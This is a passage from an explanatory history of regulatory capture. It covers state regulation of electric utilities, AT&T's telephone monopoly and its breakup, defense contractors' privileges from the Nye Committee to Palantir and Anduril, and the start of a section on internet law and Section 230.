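According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*, the convention generally thought Insull too radical, and the committee he set up to press for state commissions made no progress. Members changed their minds as city ownership became a more serious prospect. Newspapers and politicians everywhere were arguing about it, and by 1906 the Brooklyn Public Library had a reading list of more than 75 works on the subject, according to Nye's *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication*. Supporters of city ownership said a private monopoly could in effect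 tax every citizen, while opponents said a city would staff the power plant with the mayor's friends. The association formed a committee on municipal ownership in 1904, and in 1907 the committee, under a new name, published principles for state commissions.

The companies had other reasons to prefer state regulation. They needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires along its streets. Some cities gave franchises to several companies at once, and some officials threatened to license a competitor unless the existing company bribed them. Alternating current also let one plant serve many towns, so a company could have to bargain with a dozen city councils. A state commission replaced those councils with one regulator. Kodres-O'Brien (2024) points out in a review of Daniel Robert's book *Courteous Capitalism* that this also moved decisions further from the voters.

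In 1907 Wisconsin, with help from the economist John Commons, passed the law that most other states followed. Its commission could set rates, control new construction and the sale of securities, and refuse entry to any company that lacked a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". Massachusetts had regulated electric companies since 1887, and Lyon and Wilson date New York's law to 1905. Twenty-two states adopted state regulation between 1911 and 1915. The industry had helped draft regulation even before Insull. Bradley notes that the Boston Gas Company wrote most of the 1885 act that created the Massachusetts gas commission.

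### Did customers or companies gain?

George Stigler studied electricity regulation before he developed his general theory of regulation. In 1962 he and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices across states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states had no regulatory commission. They allowed for differences in income, city population, fuel prices and hydroelectric power. Prices in states with and without commissions differed by less than 5 percent, a gap that could easily have been chance. They concluded that regulators had little power over prices, because customers and capital could go elsewhere.

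Their estimate was wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that they had entered regulated states in their data as 10 instead of 1 and had used the wrong kind of logarithm. With both errors corrected, the original data give prices about a fourth lower and output more than half higher in regulated states, though the price estimate is still statistically weak.

This comparison can't show whether the commissions lowered prices, because it covers only one date and the regulated states may already have had low prices. Gregg Jarrell found that they had, in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978). By Geddes's account of the study, before regulation, states that adopted it between 1912 and 1917 had prices 45 percent lower, profits 30 percent lower and output per person 25 percent higher than states that adopted it later, after adjusting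 for differences in demand and cost. Regulation then raised average prices by 25 percent and profits by 40 percent. Jarrell concluded that competition had been working in these states and that the companies wanted commissions in order to escape it.

Jarrell's numbers could explain Peltzman's. If prices in the late-adopting states were 100, the early adopters started at 55, and a 25 percent rise would bring them to about 69. Their prices would still look low in the 1920s, even though the commissions had raised them. This example assumes that prices elsewhere stayed the same, but they did not. Unlike Geddes, Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell's result as prices falling more slowly in the early states than in others. Electricity was getting cheaper nearly everywhere, so the 25 percent is probably a comparison with what prices would otherwise have been.

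Higher prices aren't proof of capture. A company can't move a power station once it is built, so in the invented town, a city that controlled prices could push them down from $20 to $11 and the company would keep running the plant, because $11 covers fuel and service and leaves a dollar toward the interest. A corrupt official could also demand part of the difference as a bribe. Economists call the return that investors could lose like this a quasi-rent. Investors who expect to lose it won't build the next plant, so customers might be better off paying more under a commission that treats investors fairly.

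Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, used the dates when states adopted regulation to test whether its purpose was to protect utilities from corruption or to create monopoly profits. States with more generating capacity per person, and therefore more investment for a city to exploit, adopted it sooner. Neufeld concluded that the data fit protection from corruption better. Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, also studied timing and found earlier adoption in states that were wealthier, had capacity shortages, and had electricity in fewer homes. Knittel inferred that legislators were responding to failures of the existing system and to the interests of households.

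These two results are in some tension, since one links early adoption to plentiful capacity and the other to shortages. Both could be true where companies had built a lot but demand had grown even faster. Neither study measures what customers got. Companies may benefit most from a commission even if the legislature created it to protect the public.

Lyon and Wilson tested the two theories by measuring how fast private companies added generating capacity. A company that has captured its commission should charge more, sell less and need fewer generators, while one that trusts its commission should build more. They used census figures for each state every five years from 1902 to 1937, and adjusted for city growth, manufacturing, existing capacity and how heavily the companies were using it.

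Capacity grew by about 120 percent on average over five years in states without a commission, and a simple comparison shows nearly the same growth in states with one. When Lyon and Wilson allowed for lasting differences between states, growth was 46 percentage points lower under a commission, though this estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. They had stronger evidence that regulation reduced building most in fast-growing states. They estimated that without state regulation, capacity in 1937 would have been 75 percent higher in the average regulated state and 195 percent higher in California.

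The California figure is hard to believe, since it means nearly three times as many generators in the middle of the Depression. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Insull might have replied that the fall in investment was intended, because one company needs fewer plants than two. But ending wasteful duplication wouldn't explain why output also grew more slowly, as Lyon and Wilson found.

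Insull's main promise was that regulation would make borrowing cheaper. Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, examined electric companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation lowered borrowing costs only slightly. If so, there was little saving to pass on to customers.

The case for capture is stronger here than for the railroads before 1920. The industry's leaders asked for regulation, worked for it and got it, and the best available evidence suggests that prices rose and building slowed. But reformers wanted commissions too, and the city franchises that the commissions replaced were often corrupt. This looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

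### The publicity campaign and the 1935 Act

The debate over city ownership continued after states began regulating the companies, so they kept campaigning against city ownership. In the 1920s the National Electric Light Association ran a national publicity campaign and hid its role in most of it. News agencies that the industry secretly supported sent articles to newspapers, which printed them free as news. Publicity staff wrote letters to the editor and found prominent local people to sign them. Nye reports that New England newspapers carried the equivalent of 156 pages of such material in 1923, more than a tenth of it as editorials and letters. The association also circulated false statistics that made city-owned plants look worse than private ones.

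The Senate ordered a Federal Trade Commission investigation, which ran from 1928 to 1934 and found that local utilities had spent more than $25 million on publicity and advertising in 1927 alone. It is uncertain whether the campaign worked. Kodres-O'Brien notes that Robert has to rely largely on the claims of executives, who had reason not to tell shareholders they had wasted the money. Robert thinks the most effective method was having clerks be polite to customers.

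The campaign is also evidence about intent. In 1898 Insull had argued openly that public control of private companies was better than public ownership, but by the 1920s the industry was hiding who was making the argument.

State commissions regulated the operating companies that sold electricity in their state, but they mostly could not regulate the holding companies that owned shares in operating companies across many states. Holding companies could sell services to the operating companies they controlled, and under "cost plus a reasonable profit" an inflated bill from the parent could raise customers' prices. In a later study, Jarrell also found that regulated companies recorded their property at unusually high values, which raised the amount on which they could earn a return.

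Holding companies were fragile because they were built on borrowed money. In another invented example, an operating company worth $100 million is financed half by bonds and half by shares. A holding company buys half the shares for $25 million, borrowing half the price. If the operating company loses a tenth of its value, its shares fall from $50 million to $40 million, and the holding company's stake falls to $20 million. After subtracting its debt of $12.5 million, the holding company's shareholders have $7.5 million left of their original $12.5 million, a loss of 40 percent. If a second holding company owned shares in the first and had also borrowed half the price, its shareholders would lose 80 percent.

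Insull's largest holding company, Middle West Utilities, failed in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. Prosecutors charged Insull with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 1934. McDonald (1958) thinks it cruelly ironic that reformers made Insull a scapegoat after he had fought harder for public control than almost anyone in the industry. That is a fair description of Insull in 1898, but the regulation he had asked for did not cover the part of the business that collapsed.

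Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which made holding companies register with the federal securities regulator and forced most of them to shrink to a single connected system. It also barred them and their subsidiaries from giving company money to political campaigns. The Act's repeal in 2005 allows an unusually good test of whether utilities can influence their regulators, because utilities could then make such gifts in 30 states while state law still prohibited them in the other 20. Van Orden's *Power Play* compared the two groups of states before and after the repeal.

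In states where corporate political donations became legal, the return that commissions allowed utilities to earn on shareholders' investment rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to other states. This was worth about $4 million a year to each utility, while each utility's political donations rose by only about $46,000 a year. The effect was stronger in states that set no limit on corporate donations and in states where the legislature helped choose commissioners. This is much better evidence than anything from Insull's time, because the change in the law came from Washington rather than from the states' own politics. It suggests that a utility commission can become more generous to the industry long after it is created, even if its legal powers stay the same.

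### What Vail meant by universal service

Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894. By then the Bell companies had held a monopoly for about 18 years and had built mostly in cities. *Universal Service in Telephone History* (Mueller, 1994) reports that the United States had about 252,000 telephones in 1895, one for every 275 people. Rural areas had 62 percent of the population but 3 percent of the telephones.

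Thousands of independent companies then entered the business. Bell and the independents refused to connect their lines to each other, so a shop that wanted all its customers to be able to call often needed two telephones. Each side tried to attract subscribers by reaching more places than the other. According to *The Competitive Years*, a history of this period, within just over ten years the independents had over 2 million customers and Bell had about 1.3 million.

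Theodore Vail became president of AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, in 1907, just after the banker J. P. Morgan's group took control. His slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". The reasoning resembled Insull's argument that competing electric companies waste wires, but competing telephone companies also keep their customers from talking to one another. If 1,000 people split evenly between two unconnected systems, about half of the possible pairs can't call each other. The economist Richard Ely had made this point in 1900, and a Bell company had distributed a pamphlet against telephone competition in 1898.

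But this argument supports connecting the two systems at least as well as it supports merging them. If the law had required each company to accept the other's calls, customers could have reached everyone and still chosen between companies. The telephone industry's claim to be a natural monopoly was therefore weaker than it looked, at least on this point.

Vail said publicly in 1907 that AT&T had no objection to public control, provided it was "independent, intelligent, considerate, thorough and just". In a 1906 passage that *The Competitive Years* quotes, he had passed on the advice of a former city official then working for the company. The official said that regulation was bound to come and that the company might get "much less onerous" terms by agreeing to it now than by resisting. AT&T also had a reason to prefer state regulation to city regulation, because it earned about a third of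 its income in New York and Chicago, where city governments might have cut its rates.

Mueller found that Vail used "universal service" to mean a single system through which all telephone users could reach each other. People later took it to mean a telephone in every home, with subsidies for those who couldn't afford one. Many people credit the Communications Act of 1934 with making telephones for all a national goal, but the Act does not contain the phrase "universal service", and its House sponsor said that it didn't change existing law. Regulators began deliberately using long-distance revenue to hold down household bills only around 1970, when at least 85 percent of homes already had telephones.

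Mueller argues more broadly in *Universal Service* (1997) that competition spread the telephone. He writes that by 1920 Americans had telephones at a rate other developed countries did not match until the 1970s, and that the race between unconnected systems explains this better than any other single factor. Rising incomes and farm prosperity presumably helped too. But the growth came before most of the period of regulated monopoly, so AT&T, which later took credit for it, can't fairly claim it as the public's return on the bargain.

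### From the Kingsbury Commitment to the breakup

Thirty-one states set up commissions to regulate telephone companies between 1910 and 1920. The commissions generally favored a single network, usually Bell's, and set local rates closer to Bell's prices than to the independents' lower ones. The Interstate Commerce Commission gained authority over interstate calls in 1910, but over the next 24 years it considered only four cases about telephone rates.

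Antitrust law was a more serious threat. AT&T had bought control of the telegraph company Western Union in 1909, and a rival telegraph company complained to the Justice Department. In 1913 AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury offered a settlement, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, under which AT&T would sell Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines.

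This gave the public more than it might have got from a long lawsuit. Independent companies survived, and their customers could make long-distance calls. But AT&T did not have to connect its local exchanges to a competitor's in the same town, so the nuisance of having two telephones remained an argument for letting one company take over. Many independents were content with that, because regulation would protect their territories too. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with the Interstate Commerce Commission's approval, and local competition largely disappeared.

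The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1949 to make it give up Western Electric, its equipment-making subsidiary, because AT&T's operating companies bought almost all their equipment from it and regulators could not easily tell whether the prices were fair. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military work, urged the Justice Department to leave the company intact. Under the 1956 consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications, with exceptions such as government work, and license its existing patents to other American companies for free. These included early transistor patents from Bell Labs, its research arm. A House subcommittee later criticized the settlement as much too lenient, but the free patents benefited the public, and the ban kept AT&T from selling computers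 commercially for about 25 years.

AT&T also claimed the network was too delicate for anyone else to touch, and its rules forbade customers to attach any device it had not supplied. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that other people in the room couldn't overhear the call, even though it had no electrical connection to the line. The Federal Communications Commission, which had taken over telephone regulation in 1934, sided with AT&T in 1955 and found the cup harmful to the telephone system because it could muffle the voice. A federal appeals court reversed the decision the next year, noting that a caller could get the same effect with a cupped hand. It held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

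The Carterfone was a harder case because it linked the telephone to a two-way radio. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, designed a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed sound to and from the radio, so that workers in remote places such as oil fields could take calls. He sold about 3,500. AT&T warned users that they were breaking its rules, and Carter sued. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the device had not harmed the network and that the ban had been unlawful all along. AT&T could still protect the network against devices that did real damage.

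For decades AT&T justified its monopoly on equipment by pointing out that a badly made device can send dangerous voltage down a telephone line. The company responded to the ruling by making customers rent a protective connector from it. The risk justified a safety standard, and in the 1970s the commission replaced the connectors with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. People have since plugged in vast numbers of telephones, answering machines and modems without wrecking the system.

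In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, arguing that AT&T was using its local monopolies to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which began operating as seven regional groups in 1984. It kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, and was allowed to enter computing. Long-distance prices fell over the following years, while local rates rose as the old subsidy shrank.

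### What the companies claimed and what they got

Both industries were partly right about their economics. Duplicate local wires waste money, and power plants had outgrown the cities they served. But the companies also asked for protection in areas where these arguments were weak or irrelevant, such as telephone equipment and long-distance calls.

Commissions could set electric and telephone companies' prices, which made their oversight stricter on paper than what most firms faced, but it was also more comfortable because the commissions kept competitors out. The companies gained secure territories and, in the electric industry, probably higher profits. Their efforts to get this result are unusually well documented, including in Insull's speech, the advice Vail received from the city official and the trade association's hidden publicity.

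Customers gained too. They received reliable service from companies that generally had to serve everyone in their territory, and they had a complaints process that an unregulated monopoly would not have offered. They also benefited from the work of Bell Labs, which their telephone bills helped to fund. Their losses are harder to see because they consist of power plants that were never built and telephone equipment that customers were not allowed to connect.

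Little of this restraint was voluntary. AT&T stopped buying competitors in 1913 to avoid a lawsuit, and it stayed out of computing after 1956 because of a court order. When regulators let the companies decide what could be attached to a telephone, AT&T banned even a plastic cup.

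## What did defense contractors gain by being indispensable to national security?

The Defense Department helped AT&T keep its equipment subsidiary in 1956 because the military relied on the company. The military relies on large defense contractors all the time. The federal government buys most of what they make, writes the purchasing rules and audits the bills, and it has sometimes rescued a contractor that ran out of money. Unlike an electricity commission, which regulated a company that supplied other people, a Pentagon official who bargains too hard may lose one of the Pentagon's own suppliers.

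Defense contractors can claim special treatment on the grounds that the country can't defend itself without them. This is often true, since few companies can build a submarine. It is harder to say what that need justifies. Companies have cited it to support higher profits and protection from lawsuits, and it was part of the context when Congress guaranteed loans for a civilian airliner.

### The Nye Committee

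In 1934 the Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a North Dakota Republican, to investigate whether arms makers had drawn the country into the First World War. It held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses. According to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*, the committee found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy.

The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) concluded that almost all the American companies it investigated had at times, in effect, bribed foreign officials or their friends. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of a Maine shipyard asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese threat, although the paper that first ran the story had discredited the story's source.

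The committee also described how the War Department encouraged companies to sell modern weapons abroad so that they would still be in business when the next war came, even though this gave away military secrets. One general called it "vastly more important" to keep the du Pont company making propellants than to protect its manufacturing secrets. The committee warned that close ties between suppliers and the armed services created a political power that operated "in the name of patriotism" for largely selfish ends.

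The Senate cut off the committee's money in 1936 after Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of withholding information from Congress before the war. The committee did not achieve its goal of nationalizing the arms industry, but its work led to three neutrality laws, and the government began to license arms exports.

### Limiting profits in the Second World War

In 1941 Senator Harry Truman toured military bases and found that contractors were collecting a fixed profit no matter how inefficient they were. In a hypothetical case, a builder expects a camp to cost $100 million and agrees to a fee of $5 million on top of whatever it spends. If the cost rises to $150 million, the government pays $155 million and the builder still earns its $5 million.

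The Senate gave Truman a committee to investigate the national defense program. Construction at one Pennsylvania camp cost more than ten times the original estimate of $125,000, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. Employees of Wright Aeronautical, which made aircraft engines, said that managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork identifying bad parts. Some army officials called it "insubordination" to report such problems to elected officials.

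The committee also objected to "dollar-a-year men", executives who worked in government agencies for a dollar a year while still drawing their company salaries. It thought they couldn't avoid a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries", an idea close to what Kwak later called cultural capture. The committee probably saved taxpayers billions of dollars, but critics said it avoided controversial issues, including complaints that contractors discriminated in hiring.

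A fixed price gives a contractor a reason to cut costs, but in 1942 nobody knew what a new weapon should cost. The government first tried several remedies, including asking companies to refund excessive profits voluntarily. That April Congress made refunds compulsory through a process called renegotiation. The company and the government agreed on a price based on the best estimate available, and production began at once. When the real costs were known, officials compared them with the price and took back whatever profit they judged "excessive". Congress set no fixed percentage for what counted as excessive. A company that disagreed could ask the Tax Court to decide the matter afresh.

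In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let the government recover excessive profits from defense contractors. The Lichters ran a construction firm in Cincinnati and had nine subcontracts worth about $710,000. Officials judged $70,000 of their profit excessive, and after a tax credit of $42,981, the Lichters had to repay $27,019. They argued that the law was unconstitutional, but the Court reasoned that a government that could draft soldiers could certainly limit the profits of the people who supplied them.

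Renegotiation cut the average pretax profit of the companies subject to it from 18.5 to 10.8 percent of sales, according to *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010). Wartime taxes would have taken much of the refunded profit anyway. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, had to refund $3.25 million, which cost it only about $600,000 after taxes.

Companies responded very differently to renegotiation. When the instrument maker Sperry agreed to refunds and price cuts worth about $100 million, its president said that profits had been larger than it "anticipated or desired", *Time* reported. The Northern Pump Company published a pamphlet called *Dictatorship over United States Industry*. Aircraft makers argued in the Aerospace Industries Association's *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry* that officials should treat them liberally because the public interest required a strong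 aircraft industry. Congress amended the law several times but kept it throughout the war. It revived renegotiation for the Cold War and let the last board close in 1979.

### Rescuing Lockheed

Lockheed was the country's largest defense contractor in 1971, but a commercial airliner, the TriStar, nearly bankrupted it. Cost overruns on military work had already weakened the company when Rolls-Royce, which was making the TriStar's engines, went into receivership. Lockheed's banks refused to lend more without a federal guarantee. Lockheed's chairman, Daniel Haughton, said the company would fail without one, and Lockheed estimated that its failure would eliminate 60,000 jobs.

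The Nixon administration asked Congress to guarantee $250 million in loans to Lockheed. Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle* describes aerospace workers boycotting Wisconsin cheese and beer because Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin led the opposition. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, endorsed the guarantee without much enthusiasm and warned against setting a precedent for helping "any company that gets into trouble". The House approved it by 192 votes to 189, and the Senate by a single vote. Lockheed was the only company to apply, although the law was open to any large company.

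Lockheed borrowed up to $245 million under the guarantee, and in 1977 it and its banks ended the arrangement early. Comptroller General Elmer Staats, Congress's chief auditor, reported that the government had made about $30.5 million after expenses (Staats 1978, in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*). But the public had carried a risk that the banks refused to take, so the fees may still have been too low.

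The guarantee came with strong inspection rights, at least on paper. In August 1975 a Senate committee learned that Lockheed had paid at least $22 million in bribes abroad over five years, partly to sell the TriStar. Staats's auditors asked who had received the money. Lockheed refused to tell them, saying that disclosure could endanger its foreign sales, which it forecast at almost $4 billion over five years. This was awkward for the government, because Lockheed needed those sales to repay the guaranteed loans. Staats (1976) told the senators that the auditors had a legal and contractual right to the information but no power to subpoena it.

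Ordinary oversight worked better in Lockheed's case than the special arrangement made for the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to demand the company's documents, and a court ordered Lockheed to produce them. In 1977 Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials.

### The government contractor defense

The contractors' most valuable legal privilege came from the courts. In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies, claiming among other things that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the award.

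In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted by five votes to four that a contractor could have a defense against suits over injuries caused by badly designed military equipment, and sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify its reasoning. State law normally governs injuries caused by bad design, and Congress had passed no law exempting military equipment. But the Court reasoned that buying such equipment is a matter of special federal interest, so state law has to give way where it significantly conflicts with federal policy.

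Whether state law conflicts with a federal contract depends on what the government chose. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and a state's safety rule, so the rule applies. If it orders helicopters from stock by model number, it has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. But if it approves a drawing of an outward-opening hatch, a state jury that demands an inward-opening one contradicts the government's decision.

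Federal law already protects the government from lawsuits over its own policy judgments, such as how much safety to trade for combat performance. The majority reasoned that contractors who faced such suits would raise their prices, so the government would end up paying for its judgments anyway. A contractor therefore escapes liability for a defective design if it can show that:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
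2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The third condition stops a company from hiding a danger to keep its contract. But it covers only dangers the company knows about, so a company that never looks for defects has nothing to disclose. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who hadn't noticed the defect. The argument about prices is also incomplete. If judgments over a bad hatch added $20,000 to the price of each helicopter, a rival with a safer hatch could offer a lower price, and liability is partly meant to give safer products that advantage.

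Brennan cited six bills that members of Congress had introduced between 1979 and 1987 to limit contractors' liability or reimburse them for it. None had become law, despite what Brennan called "a sustained campaign" by contractors. Grumman, several business groups and the federal government then filed briefs urging the Court to rule for Sikorsky. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is good evidence of intent and action by the industry. A loss to the public is harder to show, because the government, as the customer, wanted the rule too.

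In 2026 the Court refused to extend the defense. Fluor, a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan, had hired a Taliban operative under a military program that required it to employ Afghans. He carried out a suicide bombing that killed 5 people and wounded 17, and an Army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

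The Court decided six to three that contractors are protected when they do what the government directed, but not when they violate its instructions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Fluor and the administration had argued that the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government barred the suit. The dissenters agreed and warned that such suits would let judges second-guess combat decisions. Congress could still give contractors the wider protection, as it has for atomic weapons testing.

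### The industry's promise to govern itself

In 1985, after widespread allegations of fraud in defense contracting, President Reagan appointed a commission led by David Packard, who had reluctantly testified for Lockheed in 1971. In its interim report in February 1986, the commission urged contractors to govern themselves better. That June, 18 of the largest contractors signed the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct.

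The signatories promised to adopt a written code of ethics, train employees in it, and let them report violations without fear of retaliation. They also promised to monitor their own compliance with procurement law and disclose violations to the government, share good practices with one another, and account to the public for these commitments. Each year they answered a questionnaire, and an outside body reviewed the answers. The promise to disclose violations could count as voluntary restraint, because keeping it can be very expensive.

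The code's first major test was Operation Ill Wind, an FBI investigation that became public in June 1988. Consultants had been bribing Pentagon officials for inside information on contracts and selling it to companies. More than 60 contractors, consultants and officials were convicted, including a former assistant secretary of the Navy, and the government collected over $600 million. Much of the wrongdoing began before the code could have had any effect, so the case doesn't prove that the code failed. But the FBI learned of it from a former Navy employee, not from the companies.

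Boeing is a more telling case because it had been a signatory for years. In 2004 Darleen Druyun, formerly one of the Air Force's top purchasing officials, admitted that she had negotiated a job with Boeing while still handling its business and had agreed to a higher price for its tanker aircraft than she thought appropriate. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this matter and another, in which it had obtained a competitor's documents.

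There is no good comparison of signatories with similar companies that never signed. *Regulation vs. self-governed compliance in government procurement* (2000) studied the program's perceived impact, not its effect on fraud. A comparison would be difficult because the signatories were mostly the largest contractors, which have the most contracts to cheat on and attract the most investigators.

The best evidence concerns voluntary disclosure. In 2007 the Justice Department asked for a mandatory rule, saying that few contractors had accepted the Pentagon's invitation to report suspected fraud. Since December 2008, a federal rule has required companies with larger contracts to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes and of false claims. The code influenced that rule, which also requires many contractors to have a written ethics code. But companies seldom kept their promise to disclose,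 the one that could cost them the most, until the government made disclosure compulsory.

### Signs of capture, and the power of a single buyer

People often move between the Pentagon and its suppliers. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that 14 of the largest contractors employed 1,718 former senior and purchasing officials in 2019. In an earlier study, it estimated that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on the very contracts they had once overseen. These numbers are evidence of opportunity rather than favors, and companies hire some former officials for their expertise. Investors still seem to value the connections. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) found that a company's shares rose when one of its people received a senior Pentagon appointment, and also when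 it hired a former official.

Contractors also have fewer competitors than they used to. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of its main aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, and the number of its tactical missile suppliers from 13 to 3. The Pentagon had encouraged companies to merge. In 1993 its leaders told executives that the shrinking budget could not support all their companies, and it later reimbursed some of the costs of merging.

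In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general studied 47 spare parts sold by TransDigm, the only maker of most of them. It judged the profit excessive on 46, with the excess making up $16.1 million of the $29.7 million price. The purchasing officials had mostly followed the rules. Many of the contracts were too small for the law that makes companies hand over certified cost figures, and when officials asked anyway, TransDigm usually refused. Larger contracts can also be overpriced. In 2024 Raytheon agreed to pay $428 million to settle False Claims Act allegations that it had given untruthful cost figures and billed twice for some work. The act lets the government recover money from those who defraud it.

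The best evidence that defense contractors didn't simply capture the Pentagon is *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2020), by the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan. It compares product markets that the mergers of the 1990s affected to different degrees. Where concentration rose, the Pentagon awarded more money without competition and made more use of contracts that reimburse costs, but there was no significant increase in the cost of major weapons. Their explanation is that a company with only one customer can't easily overcharge it. The Pentagon also opposed Lockheed Martin's attempt to buy Northrop Grumman in 1998, and the deal collapsed.

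The government's leverage over contractors works best on large weapons programs that senior officials watch closely, and worst on cheap parts that only one company makes. It doesn't always use that leverage to protect taxpayers. In 2026 the Pentagon used it against an AI developer that would not drop its limits on military use.

### Palantir, Anduril and the new rules

Newer contractors describe themselves quite differently from older ones. Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies, told investors in 2020 that it shared fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values. Its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and a colleague, Nicholas Zamiska, argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley owes its success partly to the American state and wasted its talent on consumer apps when it should have helped to defend the country. This appeal to character is unusual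 because it accuses other technology firms of thinking themselves exempt from a national duty. It also serves Palantir's commercial interest, since the company sells software to the military.

Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, has a more concrete claim. It says it develops products with its own money and sells them finished, while traditional contractors are paid to develop what the Pentagon specifies. The difference is real because Anduril takes the loss if a product fails.

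But these companies have also asked for new rules. In 2016 Palantir sued to enforce an existing one, a 1994 law requiring proper consideration of commercial products, which it said the Army had not given before planning to build an intelligence system. Palantir won. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, went further in a 2024 essay and in Senate testimony in January 2025, arguing that the industry had become slow and uncompetitive because the Pentagon was its only buyer.

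In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and flexible agreements that are exempt from most procurement regulations. The defense bill Congress passed that December raised the threshold for requiring certified cost figures from $2.5 million to $10 million, a change that trade groups for established contractors also supported. Congress dropped proposals, opposed by contractors, that would have helped the military repair its own equipment.

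Much of the old oversight remains. The False Claims Act still applies, and contractors must still supply cost figures on large contracts for products with no commercial market. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the Pentagon to act against underperforming contractors that bought back their own shares or paid dividends.

The main risk in the new rules is excessive profit, the problem that renegotiation was meant to solve. Suppose a company agrees to sell drones to the Pentagon for $108 million and expects them to cost $100 million to make. If the cost rises to $150 million, the company bears the loss, which is an improvement on the cost-plus contracts Truman criticized. If the cost is only $60 million, the company makes $48 million. Competition could force the price down, but without it, officials who can't see the company's costs may never learn that they overpaid.

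Defense contractors now have more to gain. In April 2026 Trump requested a $445 billion increase in the defense budget, according to Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026), which called for a new Nye Committee. In 2025 Palantir signed an agreement letting the Army buy up to $10 billion of its products over ten years. The Army also made Sankar a part-time officer that year, along with executives from Meta and OpenAI, an arrangement that recalls the dollar-a-year men.

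### What the claim of necessity brought

The country did need what the contractors made, but that was a better reason to keep a factory open than to let its owners charge what they liked or avoid liability for a bad design. It was also a weak reason to guarantee a loan for an airliner.

Defense contractors have at various times asked for tariffs, lenient profit reviews, immunity from lawsuits and other special treatment. In return they accepted audits and profit controls that most companies never face, and in wartime the government used those controls to take back a substantial share of their profits. They did get better treatment on liability than other manufacturers, which they won in court after failing to get it from Congress.

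Companies gained from this, and so did the armed forces, which got weapons from suppliers that might otherwise have left the business. The losers included injured service members who could not sue and taxpayers who overpaid for parts with a single supplier. Weak capture seems to describe some areas, such as spare parts and perhaps liability, but not the whole system, because the Pentagon has often wanted the same things as its suppliers for its own reasons.

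Defense contractors' voluntary limits did little when following them was costly. During World War II, the government replaced appeals for refunds with compulsory renegotiation of contracts, and after 2008 the law required contractors to report fraud, which they had previously only promised to do.

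## What did social media firms claim, and what did three decades of special treatment produce?

Defense contractors won their protection from lawsuits in court, while Congress gave internet companies theirs in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. Many people at the time thought of the internet as a new kind of place that the usual rules might ruin, and social media firms inherited both that idea and the law.

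### A place with its own law

On February 8, 1996, John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the world's governments. Barlow was speaking for himself rather than a company, and he was angry about the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed that day. The Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997, but Section 230 of the Act, which nobody had challenged, survived.

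The belief that the internet needs its own rules has produced stricter rules as well as looser ones. The law professor Eric Goldman calls this belief "internet exceptionalism" and describes three waves of it in InformIT's *The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism*. In the mid-1990s, some regulators thought the internet might become a utopia and tried to protect it from disruption. Goldman's main example is Section 230. In a second, paranoid wave, lawmakers treated online activity more harshly than its offline equivalent. Dozens of states banned hunting by remote control over the internet, which hardly anyone had tried. In the third wave, lawmakers began to write separate rules for particular kinds of site, such as social networks.

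### How Section 230 works

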